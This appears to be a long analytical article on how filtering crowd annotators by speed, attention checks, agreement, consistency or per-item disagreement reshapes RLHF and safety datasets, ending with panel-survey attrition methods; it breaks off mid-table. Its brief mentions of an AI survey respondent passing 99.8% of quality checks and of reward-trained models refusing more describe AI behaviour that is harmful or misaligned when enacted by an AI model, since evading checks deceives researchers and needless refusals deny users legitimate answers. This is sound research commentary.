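For DICES-350, the researchers calculated how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. A high share of very fast ratings suggests inattention regardless of which labels the person chose. But workers can adapt to time limits. In the MTurk survey, 41.5% said that when a task has a minimum time, they do other things until it has passed, and 22.4% said an employer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work for speed unless the speed was humanly impossible.

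Questions with known answers work as a spam filter only if the answers are beyond dispute. In DICES-350, safety experts at Google also labeled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert label was unsafe and the majority label was safe. A developer who used the expert labels as a test would fail many people for holding the majority opinion.

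Attention checks avoid matters of opinion by giving an explicit instruction, such as "select 'disagree' for this item", but they miss many inattentive people. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) cites a 2020 study of online polls in which some respondents said they approved of or supported everything they were asked about. In that study, 84% of the "bogus" respondents passed traditional attention checks.

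AI makes these checks even less reliable. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. It is less certain how many real respondents use such tools. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found no such infiltration yet. Both research groups include employees of Prolific, which recruits survey participants. An AI that gives conventional answers would probably also pass an agreement filter.

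*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends keystroke tracking, open-ended attention checks and explicit instructions about AI use. But researchers can be too quick to accuse workers of using AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Of these 44, 38.6% had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers. According to the paper, the signals behind such decisions are often unreliable, so some of the rejected work may have been genuine.

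### Who fails attention checks

Removing people who fail attention checks can change the makeup of a dataset, even though the checks don't measure opinions. Blatte and Schaffner review studies in which young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail, though they note that not every study found this. In one survey on climate change, nearly 58% of people missed an instruction in the text of a question. They differed from the main sample on five measures of attitude, so removing them would have changed the survey's results on those attitudes.

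Keeping every respondent can distort results too. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2019) also found more inattention among young and less educated people. Inattentive respondents answered faster and less consistently, and ignoring their inattention distorted the picture of political attitudes. If a group contains more careless respondents, its unfiltered answers represent its sincere members badly, but removing the careless ones leaves the group underrepresented.

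Some people fail attention checks because of how the checks are designed. The polling company YouGov found that removing a line break from an attention check significantly improved the pass rate among people with small screens. In its survey, 61% of respondents used a mobile device, and phone users are more often young, less educated or on lower incomes. Checking the layout on a phone is an easy way to avoid losing attentive people from these groups.

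The DICES-350 quality review also affected groups unequally. Comparing the raters before and after it shows that Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of the 61 men (23%) but only 5 of the 62 women (8%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, though gender is only one of several traits one could compare. They removed none of the 22 Latine raters and between 17% and 21% of each other ethnic group. They removed 13% of Generation Z raters, 22% of millennials and 13% of older raters, so the youngest raters did not have the highest removal rate, although the survey research might suggest they would.

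The men's share of the dataset fell from 50% to 45%, a modest change compared with what a strict agreement cutoff can cause. Weighting each remaining man by 1.30 and each remaining woman by 1.09 would restore the original balance. This works well if the people removed were careless. If some were sincere people who worked fast and held unusual views, the weights would restore the balance of men and women but not those views.

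## PRISM and PluriHarms: removing annotators who contradict themselves

Developers can also check whether an annotator answers the same or similar questions consistently. This looks fairer than filtering by agreement with others. In the two-camps example, a careful minority annotator would pass as easily as a careful majority one, because nobody compares her with the other camp.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for such checks in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* and try them on two public datasets. They find that many annotators contradict themselves, and that the more consistent annotators in one dataset judge content more harshly. Filtering on consistency could therefore change the average opinion in the data, even though it doesn't depend on whether annotators agree with the majority.

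### Answers without an opinion behind them

The argument starts from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists including Paul Slovic later showed that people often form a preference while answering, so the wording affects the result. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

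Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large swings on content that gives no reason for them | Exclude or count for less |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for different wordings | Ask better questions, interpret cautiously |
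| Measurement artifact | A misread task, or a criterion that people understand differently | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Similar scores across repeats and wordings | Use for training |

The case for removal is strongest for non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no view, because they contain no information about what anyone wants. Suppose 40% of annotators always prefer reply A, 20% always prefer B, and the other 40% have no view and pick at random. A then gets 60% of the votes. Without the random answers, A gets 67%, which is the correct share among people who have a preference, and its lead over B in a reward model's scores rises from 0.41 to 0.69.

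But the same 40% might be torn between two good arguments and favor a different one each time. Their answers would look the same in the data as those of indifferent annotators, and removing them would make the population seem more decided than it is. A consistency filter therefore needs a way to distinguish ambivalence from indifference.

### How often people contradicted themselves

In the PRISM dataset, people wrote their own prompts and rated chatbots' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs, or 19.9%.

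That figure is weaker evidence of self-contradiction than it seems. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the person rated different answers to the same prompt and may have liked one better. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and chatbot. The paper doesn't report how many such exact repeats received similar scores, so their rate of inconsistency can't be calculated.

The inconsistency rate depends heavily on which pairs are compared. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, which used the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that participants saw up to four chatbots' answers to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in all. The larger set therefore probably consists mostly of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If so, the 54.9% largely measures people preferring one chatbot to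 another, which PRISM was built to record.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game) at 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical case of constructed preference, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what she had in mind.

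The slider may have caused some of these swings. Four of the published examples, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the annotator was indifferent or barely touched the slider. PRISM acknowledges that rating on a scale adds noise within each person's scores. Some of the repeated answers may also have appeared on screen together, because after the opening turn PRISM showed two answers from the same chatbot, and these could be identical. An annotator might then have raised one slider to continue the conversation, without thinking that answer was better.

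The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains harm ratings from 100 people in the United States. Each person rated the same 150 prompts once, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Because no prompt was repeated exactly, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores within seven pairs of similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%).

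This count includes many sensible judgments. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt worse, in one case because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 106 of the 240 flagged comparisons, the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers thought was the right direction. A filter based on the 35.7% figure would penalize these annotators for noticing the difference.

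Their more careful count is much lower. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons. Together, these are 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%.

Similar prompts in the dataset may not be equivalent, since they could be versions that were meant to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. On a pair of requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average ratings were 80 and 65, so annotators as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. But one person rated the first 100 and the second 0, which is hard to defend even if the prompts do differ in harm.

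In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked four chatbots after talking to them. Kirk and colleagues report that the highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, although nearly all of these participants stood by their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. People with stable principles can still give inconsistent scores, so a strict consistency cutoff would remove many of them.

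### Why the filter makes the data stricter

To study the effect on harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to a different measure. They had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size.

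A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. A lower ratio means they vary less within the theme, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of a stable preference.

The more consistent half of annotators, those with the lower ratios, rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would raise the dataset's average harm rating by 6.6 points, half the gap. A model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more.

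This change would not show up in the annotators' demographics. Ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion barely predicted the ratio, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level, although small effects are still possible with 97 annotators in the analysis. Li and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. The filtered group could therefore have almost the same demographic makeup as the full group but a stricter average opinion, and demographic weights could not correct that difference.

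### Possible causes of the correlation

Ratings clustered near the ends of the scale could explain some of the correlation. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never differ from herself by 15 points, so she would look consistent under the pair test just because she is strict. This affects the ratio less, because ratings in her random sets also vary little, so both variances are smaller.

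The ceiling can still distort the ratio within a theme. Suppose one annotator rates five mild prompts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five serious ones 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Her ratio is 0.27 in both themes. A stricter annotator rates each prompt 30 points higher but cannot go above 100, so four of her five serious ratings are 100. Her ratio falls to 0.04 in the serious theme but rises to 0.48 in the mild one, and the average hardly changes. The ceiling therefore creates a correlation only if serious themes count for more in the average. That is plausible because a plainly harmful prompt fits more harm categories than a benign one, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't test it.

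Random answers could also contribute to the gap, but it is too large for them to be the main cause. Random answers average 50, so they lower an annotator's mean if careful people rate the content higher than that, and they push her ratio towards 1. If the consistent half averaged 70, about two thirds of the other half's answers would have to be random to produce a 13.2-point difference, and most people that careless would have failed the dataset's attention checks.

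A more serious problem with the measure is that prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who judges each case separately gets a higher ratio than one who reacts to the topic. On average, people rated a question about how a middle school records grades at 28, and a question about how to make children under 12 trust someone online at 86. If both fall under the same theme, an annotator who gave these average ratings would look inconsistent, while one who rated every mention of children at 90 would look stable.

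The 13.2 points may therefore arise because people who distinguish between cases find fewer of them harmful, which would be a good reason to keep those people. The result doesn't show that people who contradict themselves are more permissive. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking the same people about the same prompts again.

### The 18.6% of flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to be a mistake. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11.

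On the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, keeping only the consistent half of annotators flipped 11.3% of labels, and keeping only the inconsistent half flipped 7.3%. The figure for removing inconsistent annotators should therefore be 11.3%, not about 18.6%, which is the sum of the two (28 of 150, or 18.67%). No project would apply both filters, since each keeps the people the other removes.

Even that figure needs a baseline, because small panels often disagree by chance. If a share p of annotators would call a prompt harmful, a random panel of five does so by majority with probability

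P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²,

and two such panels reach different verdicts with probability 2P(1 − P):

| Share who would call the prompt harmful | Chance that two random panels of five disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

If the 150 prompts were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two random panels would disagree on about 32 of them without any filter. PluriHarms oversamples borderline prompts, so the true number could be higher. A count of 17 from single panels would therefore not be evidence that the filter had any effect.

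But the simulation drew repeatedly, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they combined the draws. If they took the most common verdict over many panels, most of the random variation would cancel out. Assuming the same even spread, a random half of the annotators would then flip about 6 labels, so 17 flips would suggest a real effect. Running the simulation on randomly chosen halves would show whether the effect is real, and it needs only the existing ratings.

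### Inattention and better noise models

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that the inconsistent annotators were not paying attention. They reply that Li and colleagues had already excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks, and that the remaining annotators rated obviously harmful prompts at 92 on average and obviously benign ones at 7. Inattention should have brought those averages closer together.

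Passing the three checks rules out constant inattention but not occasional lapses. Someone who loses focus on 5% of prompts has an 86% chance of passing all three, and will answer seven or eight of the 150 prompts carelessly.

One of the equivalent pairs gives a rough estimate of how much lapses matter. It was about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which hardly anyone would find harmful, yet 5% of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. The figure was 24% for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about looking for security flaws in an app. Lapses at the Goldman Sachs rate would explain only about a fifth of these large gaps. The rest could come from constructed preferences or from real differences between the prompts.

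Ghafouri and colleagues' argument for PRISM is weaker. They point out that inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, were always non-attitudes, while those of value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences, and they consider this hard to explain by inattention. But they classified the ratings partly by type of content. An annotator who rates a greeting carelessly would produce the same scores as one who has no opinion about greetings.

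Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise, and could use a richer noise model instead of removing annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea, but note that the usual models treat errors as random and so expect them to cancel out over many labels, which errors that depend on wording or task design do not. They suggest that future models represent these patterns explicitly, and that developers could give less weight to unreliable annotators in the meantime.

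Giving less consistent annotators less weight shifts the data in the same direction as removing them, but by a smaller amount. If each annotator in the less consistent half of PluriHarms counted half as much, the average harm rating would rise by 2.2 points, compared with 6.6 if they were removed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

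### When a consistency filter is justified

A consistency filter is easiest to justify when it uses exact repeats of questions that people should easily answer the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which can identify someone who answers at random but is too few for a precise cutoff. With 20 repeats, an annotator who is consistent 80% of the time can score anywhere from 60% to 95% by chance.

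The greeting example supports removing greetings more than removing the annotator. If many people contradict themselves on one kind of prompt, the prompt is probably the cause, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving generic content out of preference data. They also recommend an "unsure" option for people without an opinion. A developer has grounds to remove an annotator who often reverses herself on clear questions, where ambivalence is an unlikely explanation.

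Annotators can each be consistent without answering thoughtfully or understanding the question in the same way. Someone who always picks the longer reply is consistent, and so is a spam annotator who marks everything "safe". Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, even if the developer meant something else.

Inconsistency on contested questions does not by itself justify removing an annotator, since people who see both sides are more likely to waver. Before removing anyone, a developer could compare the average opinions of the people who would stay and those who would be removed. If they differ as much as in PluriHarms, the filter would also determine how strict the model becomes, and the developer would need a separate reason for wanting it stricter.

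## HelpSteer2 and a US-German rating study: removing disagreement item by item

Developers can also remove disagreement one item at a time, without dismissing any annotators. The chipmaker NVIDIA published detailed rules for doing this in HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models.

### Keeping the three closest ratings

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US annotators working through Scale AI rated two replies to each of some 10,000 prompts, scoring helpfulness and four other qualities from 0 to 4. Three people rated each reply, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators, so about one case in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. It then dropped a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either reply still differed by more than two points, which removed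 about 10% of the samples.

Scale AI also removed the work of HelpSteer2 annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently agreed too little with others. Altogether, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. The item rules account for a loss of only about 21%, since keeping three ratings on 90% of the samples uses an average of 2.7 of the 3.41 ratings per sample. Scale AI's checks presumably account for the rest.

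A companion dataset shows the effect of the item rules more cleanly. The same project asked annotators to compare the two replies directly, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw comparisons, weighted to penalize large gaps more than small ones. They kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs whose three scores still spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843 without any relabeling. They then excluded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average score rounded to zero, such as pairs scored −1, −1 and 1, and kappa reached 0.878. The two exclusions removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118.

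Suppose five annotators score a pair of responses −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Three prefer Response 1 and two prefer Response 2, one of them strongly. HelpSteer2 keeps only the three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1. Their average of −1.67 rounds to −2, so the dataset records that Response 1 is better. Two annotators chosen at random from the original five would agree on the better response 40% of the time, while the three whose scores remain all agree on it. In the training method that worked best for NVIDIA, this pair counts twice as much as one with a slight preference.

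When a pair has five scores, the researchers can never drop it for having scores too far apart, because at least three people must favor the same reply and scores on the same side of the scale are at most two points apart. NVIDIA's published example of a dropped pair has only four scores (−3, −1, 2 and 3). With any fifth score, the researchers would have kept the pair, and the side that score fell on would have decided the label. Even if five people chose between two replies by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same one, so the filtered data would show perfect agreement.

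The same thing happens to the contested items in the two-camps example if five people rate each item and people in the same camp give similar scores. The three closest scores then always come from one camp, so agreement rises from 58% to 100%. The minority's view becomes the label on only 16% of contested items, even though minority annotators are still 30% of the workforce.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still applies the same rule, to more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 annotators, and reports a kappa of 0.89. It explains that a wide spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The label needs correcting if annotators missed something, but if the task is subjective, the spread accurately reflects what people want.

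### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined which of these explanations is more common in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including ratings for the HelpSteer2 items that NVIDIA had dropped. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of replies rated by 227 annotators. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair, and the official label is the majority vote.

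Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have several causes:

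| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
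| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In a typical dispute over length, annotators had to choose between a 356-word and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. HelpSteer2 has almost no disputes about refusals, probably because NVIDIA excluded unsafe content. Its filter therefore removed mostly disagreements about length, layout and taste, so it is weak evidence of how many moral dissenters' ratings a similar rule would remove from a safety dataset.

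Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies. Two replies usually differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a careless click could be mistaken for one about length. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether length differences are more common in the disputed pairs. The categories also leave room for judgment, since the three researchers who classified the same pairs reached a kappa of only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

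### Reward models cannot tell which pairs are divided

A reward model should give two replies similar scores when people are divided, and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs from it. They measured how often a model's scores were closer together for a randomly chosen divided pair than for a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Random guessing would give 50%. The standard models got 44–49%, and two large public reward models got 40% and 49% on MultiPref.

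These models had the same problem when they trained on every annotation instead of the majority's choice. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the model's average probability for its preferred reply fell from 79% to 67%. The extra labels therefore made it less confident, but the drop was not specific to divided pairs. In the earlier calculation, a 70–30 split produced a smaller lead because many people had labeled the same two replies. With new replies, a model has to predict disagreement from the text alone.

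Zhang and colleagues got better results from a model that predicts both an average score for each reply and how much people's scores will vary. It predicted which reply people preferred as well as the standard model did, but it was still weak at detecting disagreement, ranking divided pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Developers who want a model to learn where people disagree need to keep the dissenting ratings and use a model that can represent them.

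The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often in the divided MultiPref pairs (74%) as in the pairs with high agreement (73%).

### What happens to the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how the treatment of rater disagreement affects a finished language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

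Some of the differences followed group lines. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds and not distances on the five-point scale.)

The researchers then trained seven language models, directly on preferences and without a separate reward model, using five ways of handling the disagreement:

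| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The choice between these two methods also had a larger effect than the raters' gender. The methods differed by 0.084, while models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.

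Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the better methods also use more of the ratings, which could explain the results more simply. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 replies, so the full-agreement method has only about 260 to learn from. Its poor result could come mostly from the lack of data.

Averaging did almost as well as keeping everything, although it also reduces each reply's ratings to a single number and hides who dissented. If the order of raters is arbitrary, using only the first person's rating gives a view held by 30% of raters about 30% of the labels, more than it would get under majority voting. If minority views lowered toxicity, this method should have beaten majority voting, but it did slightly worse. Noise better explains the difference between averaging and using the first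 rating, since averaging uses three people's judgments instead of one.

According to a longer 2025 version of the paper, the researchers removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or showing suspicious patterns such as identical ratings on all five qualities. The study therefore supports keeping disagreement among people who seem to be paying attention, but it does not show that developers should keep every rating they collect.

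### Lower toxicity and better representation

A less toxic model may represent people's views better, or it may simply be stricter. Ali and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to score toxicity, so every trained model was measured against a single standard. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time. A model that refused every request would score extremely well on this measure, but it would frustrate everyone who wanted an answer.

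Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic. Reducing toxicity further would bring a model closer to women's average view and further from men's. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. Many of the prompts were openly hostile, and a developer could reasonably want polite answers to them whatever the average man or woman thinks. In that case the developer is choosing a standard, and the toxicity score measures only how well the model meets it.

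To test whether keeping all ratings improves representation, researchers could have new participants from each group rate the trained models' replies. If it does, the groups least satisfied with the majority-vote model should be more satisfied with the model trained on all ratings. An average over all participants wouldn't be enough, because it could rise even if a minority became less satisfied.

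### When several answers are acceptable

Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written replies to prompts based on local online discussions. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies had majority support. A dataset that records only one winner per prompt would lose the others. The researchers illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

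The 79% almost entirely reflects how often participants accepted replies. They accepted 625 of the 963 they judged, or 65%. If every judgment had been a random draw with that probability, a reply would have won at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and at least two replies would have done so on 80% of the prompts. The 79% therefore doesn't show that different replies appealed to different cultural groups. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, since some participants defended a losing reply on local or practical grounds.

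Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random without balancing the three raters' backgrounds, so a majority could be three people from the same community. They do not present their results as estimates for Malaysia, and they did not train a reward model. Their participants also answered a different question from the one most annotators are asked. Someone can find two replies acceptable and still clearly prefer one, and a comparison would record that preference correctly. The study is most relevant to developers who treat the losing reply as a bad answer, when it may only be second-best.

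### The case for dropping contested items

The best argument for NVIDIA's rules is that they improved its reward models. Wang and colleagues retrained their preference model with less filtering and compared the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a designated better reply:

| Training data | Overall score | Hardest chat comparisons | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closest scores, wide-spread pairs dropped | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
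| Three closest scores, wide-spread pairs kept | 92.7 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| All scores, wide-spread pairs kept | 92.3 | 82.2 | 93.2 |

The filtered data gave better results even though there was less of it. Contradictory labels on the same pair partly cancel out in training, and some of them are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the replies behind 24% of the disputes in HelpSteer2, and an annotator who misses a false statement has made a mistake, not expressed a minority view. For replies to factual questions, dropping a disputed item can take less work than finding out who was right.

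But the gain is only 1.4 points, and RewardBench favors this kind of filtering because every pair in it has one correct choice, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that people are divided. By 2025, Wang and colleagues no longer considered the benchmark relevant for the best reward models, which scored above 95%, and noted that formatting revealed some of the answers. Their HelpSteer3-Preference models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder replacement. They trained these models on filtered data too, so the score alone doesn't show how much the filtering helped.

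A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, compared with 66.1 for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per reply. Dropping disagreement can explain only part of this improvement, because HelpSteer2's replies also came from stronger models and its annotators had better instructions.

Zhang and colleagues, who argue for learning from disagreement in training, recommend removing items that divide annotators from general benchmarks. They used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores replies to real users' requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. When a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, it lost in five of six cases. Such a benchmark penalizes a developer for choosing a cautious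 policy, even one that many people would support.

This is a good reason to remove those prompts from a test of general ability, but not to delete them altogether, because they are the ones that can show whose policy a model follows. A developer could report them separately, with the share of people on each side, but only if someone has kept the individual ratings, as NVIDIA did for the HelpSteer2 items it dropped.

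## The Panel Study of Income Dynamics: how a long-running survey tests for biased dropout

Survey statisticians have long studied selective attrition in panels, which are surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Researchers still have the earlier answers of people who drop out, so they can check how those people already differed from the ones who stayed. The University of Michigan has run one such panel, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), since 1968.

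The PSID grew out of an effort to assess Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. It started with 4,802 families, 2,930 from a nationally representative sample and 1,872 from a survey of low-income households. Interviewers have followed the members of those families ever since, including children who moved out and started their own households. According to the *PSID-2023 Main Interview User Manual* (Beaule, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), 2,647 of the 18,233 original members were still present in 2023. Many of the others had died, and in 1997 the PSID itself dropped about 5,600 people because it could not afford to interview everyone.

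### Half the sample lost by 1989

The PSID's first follow-up, in 1969, missed 11% of the families. From 1970 to 1989, the survey interviewed 97–99% of the previous year's families each year, but losing 2% a year removes a third of a sample in 20 years. Deaths added to these losses, and by 1989 only 49% of the original members remained.

Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998), in *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, examined whether these losses had distorted the survey. They went back to the first interviews and compared people who later left with people who stayed. For an outcome such as earnings, the test is a regression:

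1968 earnings = effect of recorded traits + c × (1 if the person later left, 0 if not) + error.

If c is close to zero, leavers earned about as much as stayers with the same age, education and other traits. If c is clearly negative, the survey has lost people who earned less than those traits would predict.

People who left the PSID were poorer on average than those who stayed, and their earnings, marriages and addresses had been less stable. Yet Fitzgerald and colleagues found no strong evidence that attrition had made the survey seriously less representative of the population. The traits they examined explained very little of the attrition, and the differences between leavers and stayers shrank over time.

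The earnings gap between leavers and stayers fades because a person's income in any one year combines a lasting level with temporary ups and downs. Suppose the leavers earned 10% less than the stayers in 1968, but half of that gap was temporary. Two decades later the gap would be 5%, and since the leavers make up half the sample, losing them would raise average earnings by only about 2.5%.

This reassurance may not extend to annotators' opinions. A moral conviction can last much longer than a bad year at work, and most people who returned for PRISM-X still stood by their earlier views on AI. If dropout leaves a stable view underrepresented, that view will stay underrepresented.

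Lemay (2009), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition*, repeated the analysis and got closely matching results. Lemay also extended it to 2005, when less than a third of the original members remained. Traits recorded in 1968 could give puzzling results when used to explain departures decades later, and more recent circumstances were more informative. People were more likely to leave if they didn't own their home, had no young children in the household or had lived in an institution. Lemay also separated people who refused an interview from people interviewers couldn't reach, because the two groups leave for different reasons. An annotation project would likewise need to separate annotators who quit from those who were dismissed.

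### Random, explained and nonignorable dropout

Lemay could not establish whether changes in people's lives had caused them to leave the PSID, because the survey has no answers from them after their last interview. Statisticians classify dropout by how much this missing information matters.

Dropout is random if a person's chance of leaving is unrelated to her answers or traits. Dropout is explained by recorded traits if that chance varies with information in the records, including earlier answers, but not with what she would answer now once those records are taken into account. Statisticians confusingly call this "missing at random". Nonignorable dropout depends on the unrecorded answer, even among people with identical records. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, give the example of a household that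 moves away after its main earner loses a job. If the survey loses track of such households, it will overestimate how much incomes have grown.

| Dropout | Example among annotators | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The vendor ends some contracts by lottery | No correction, although the averages become less precise |
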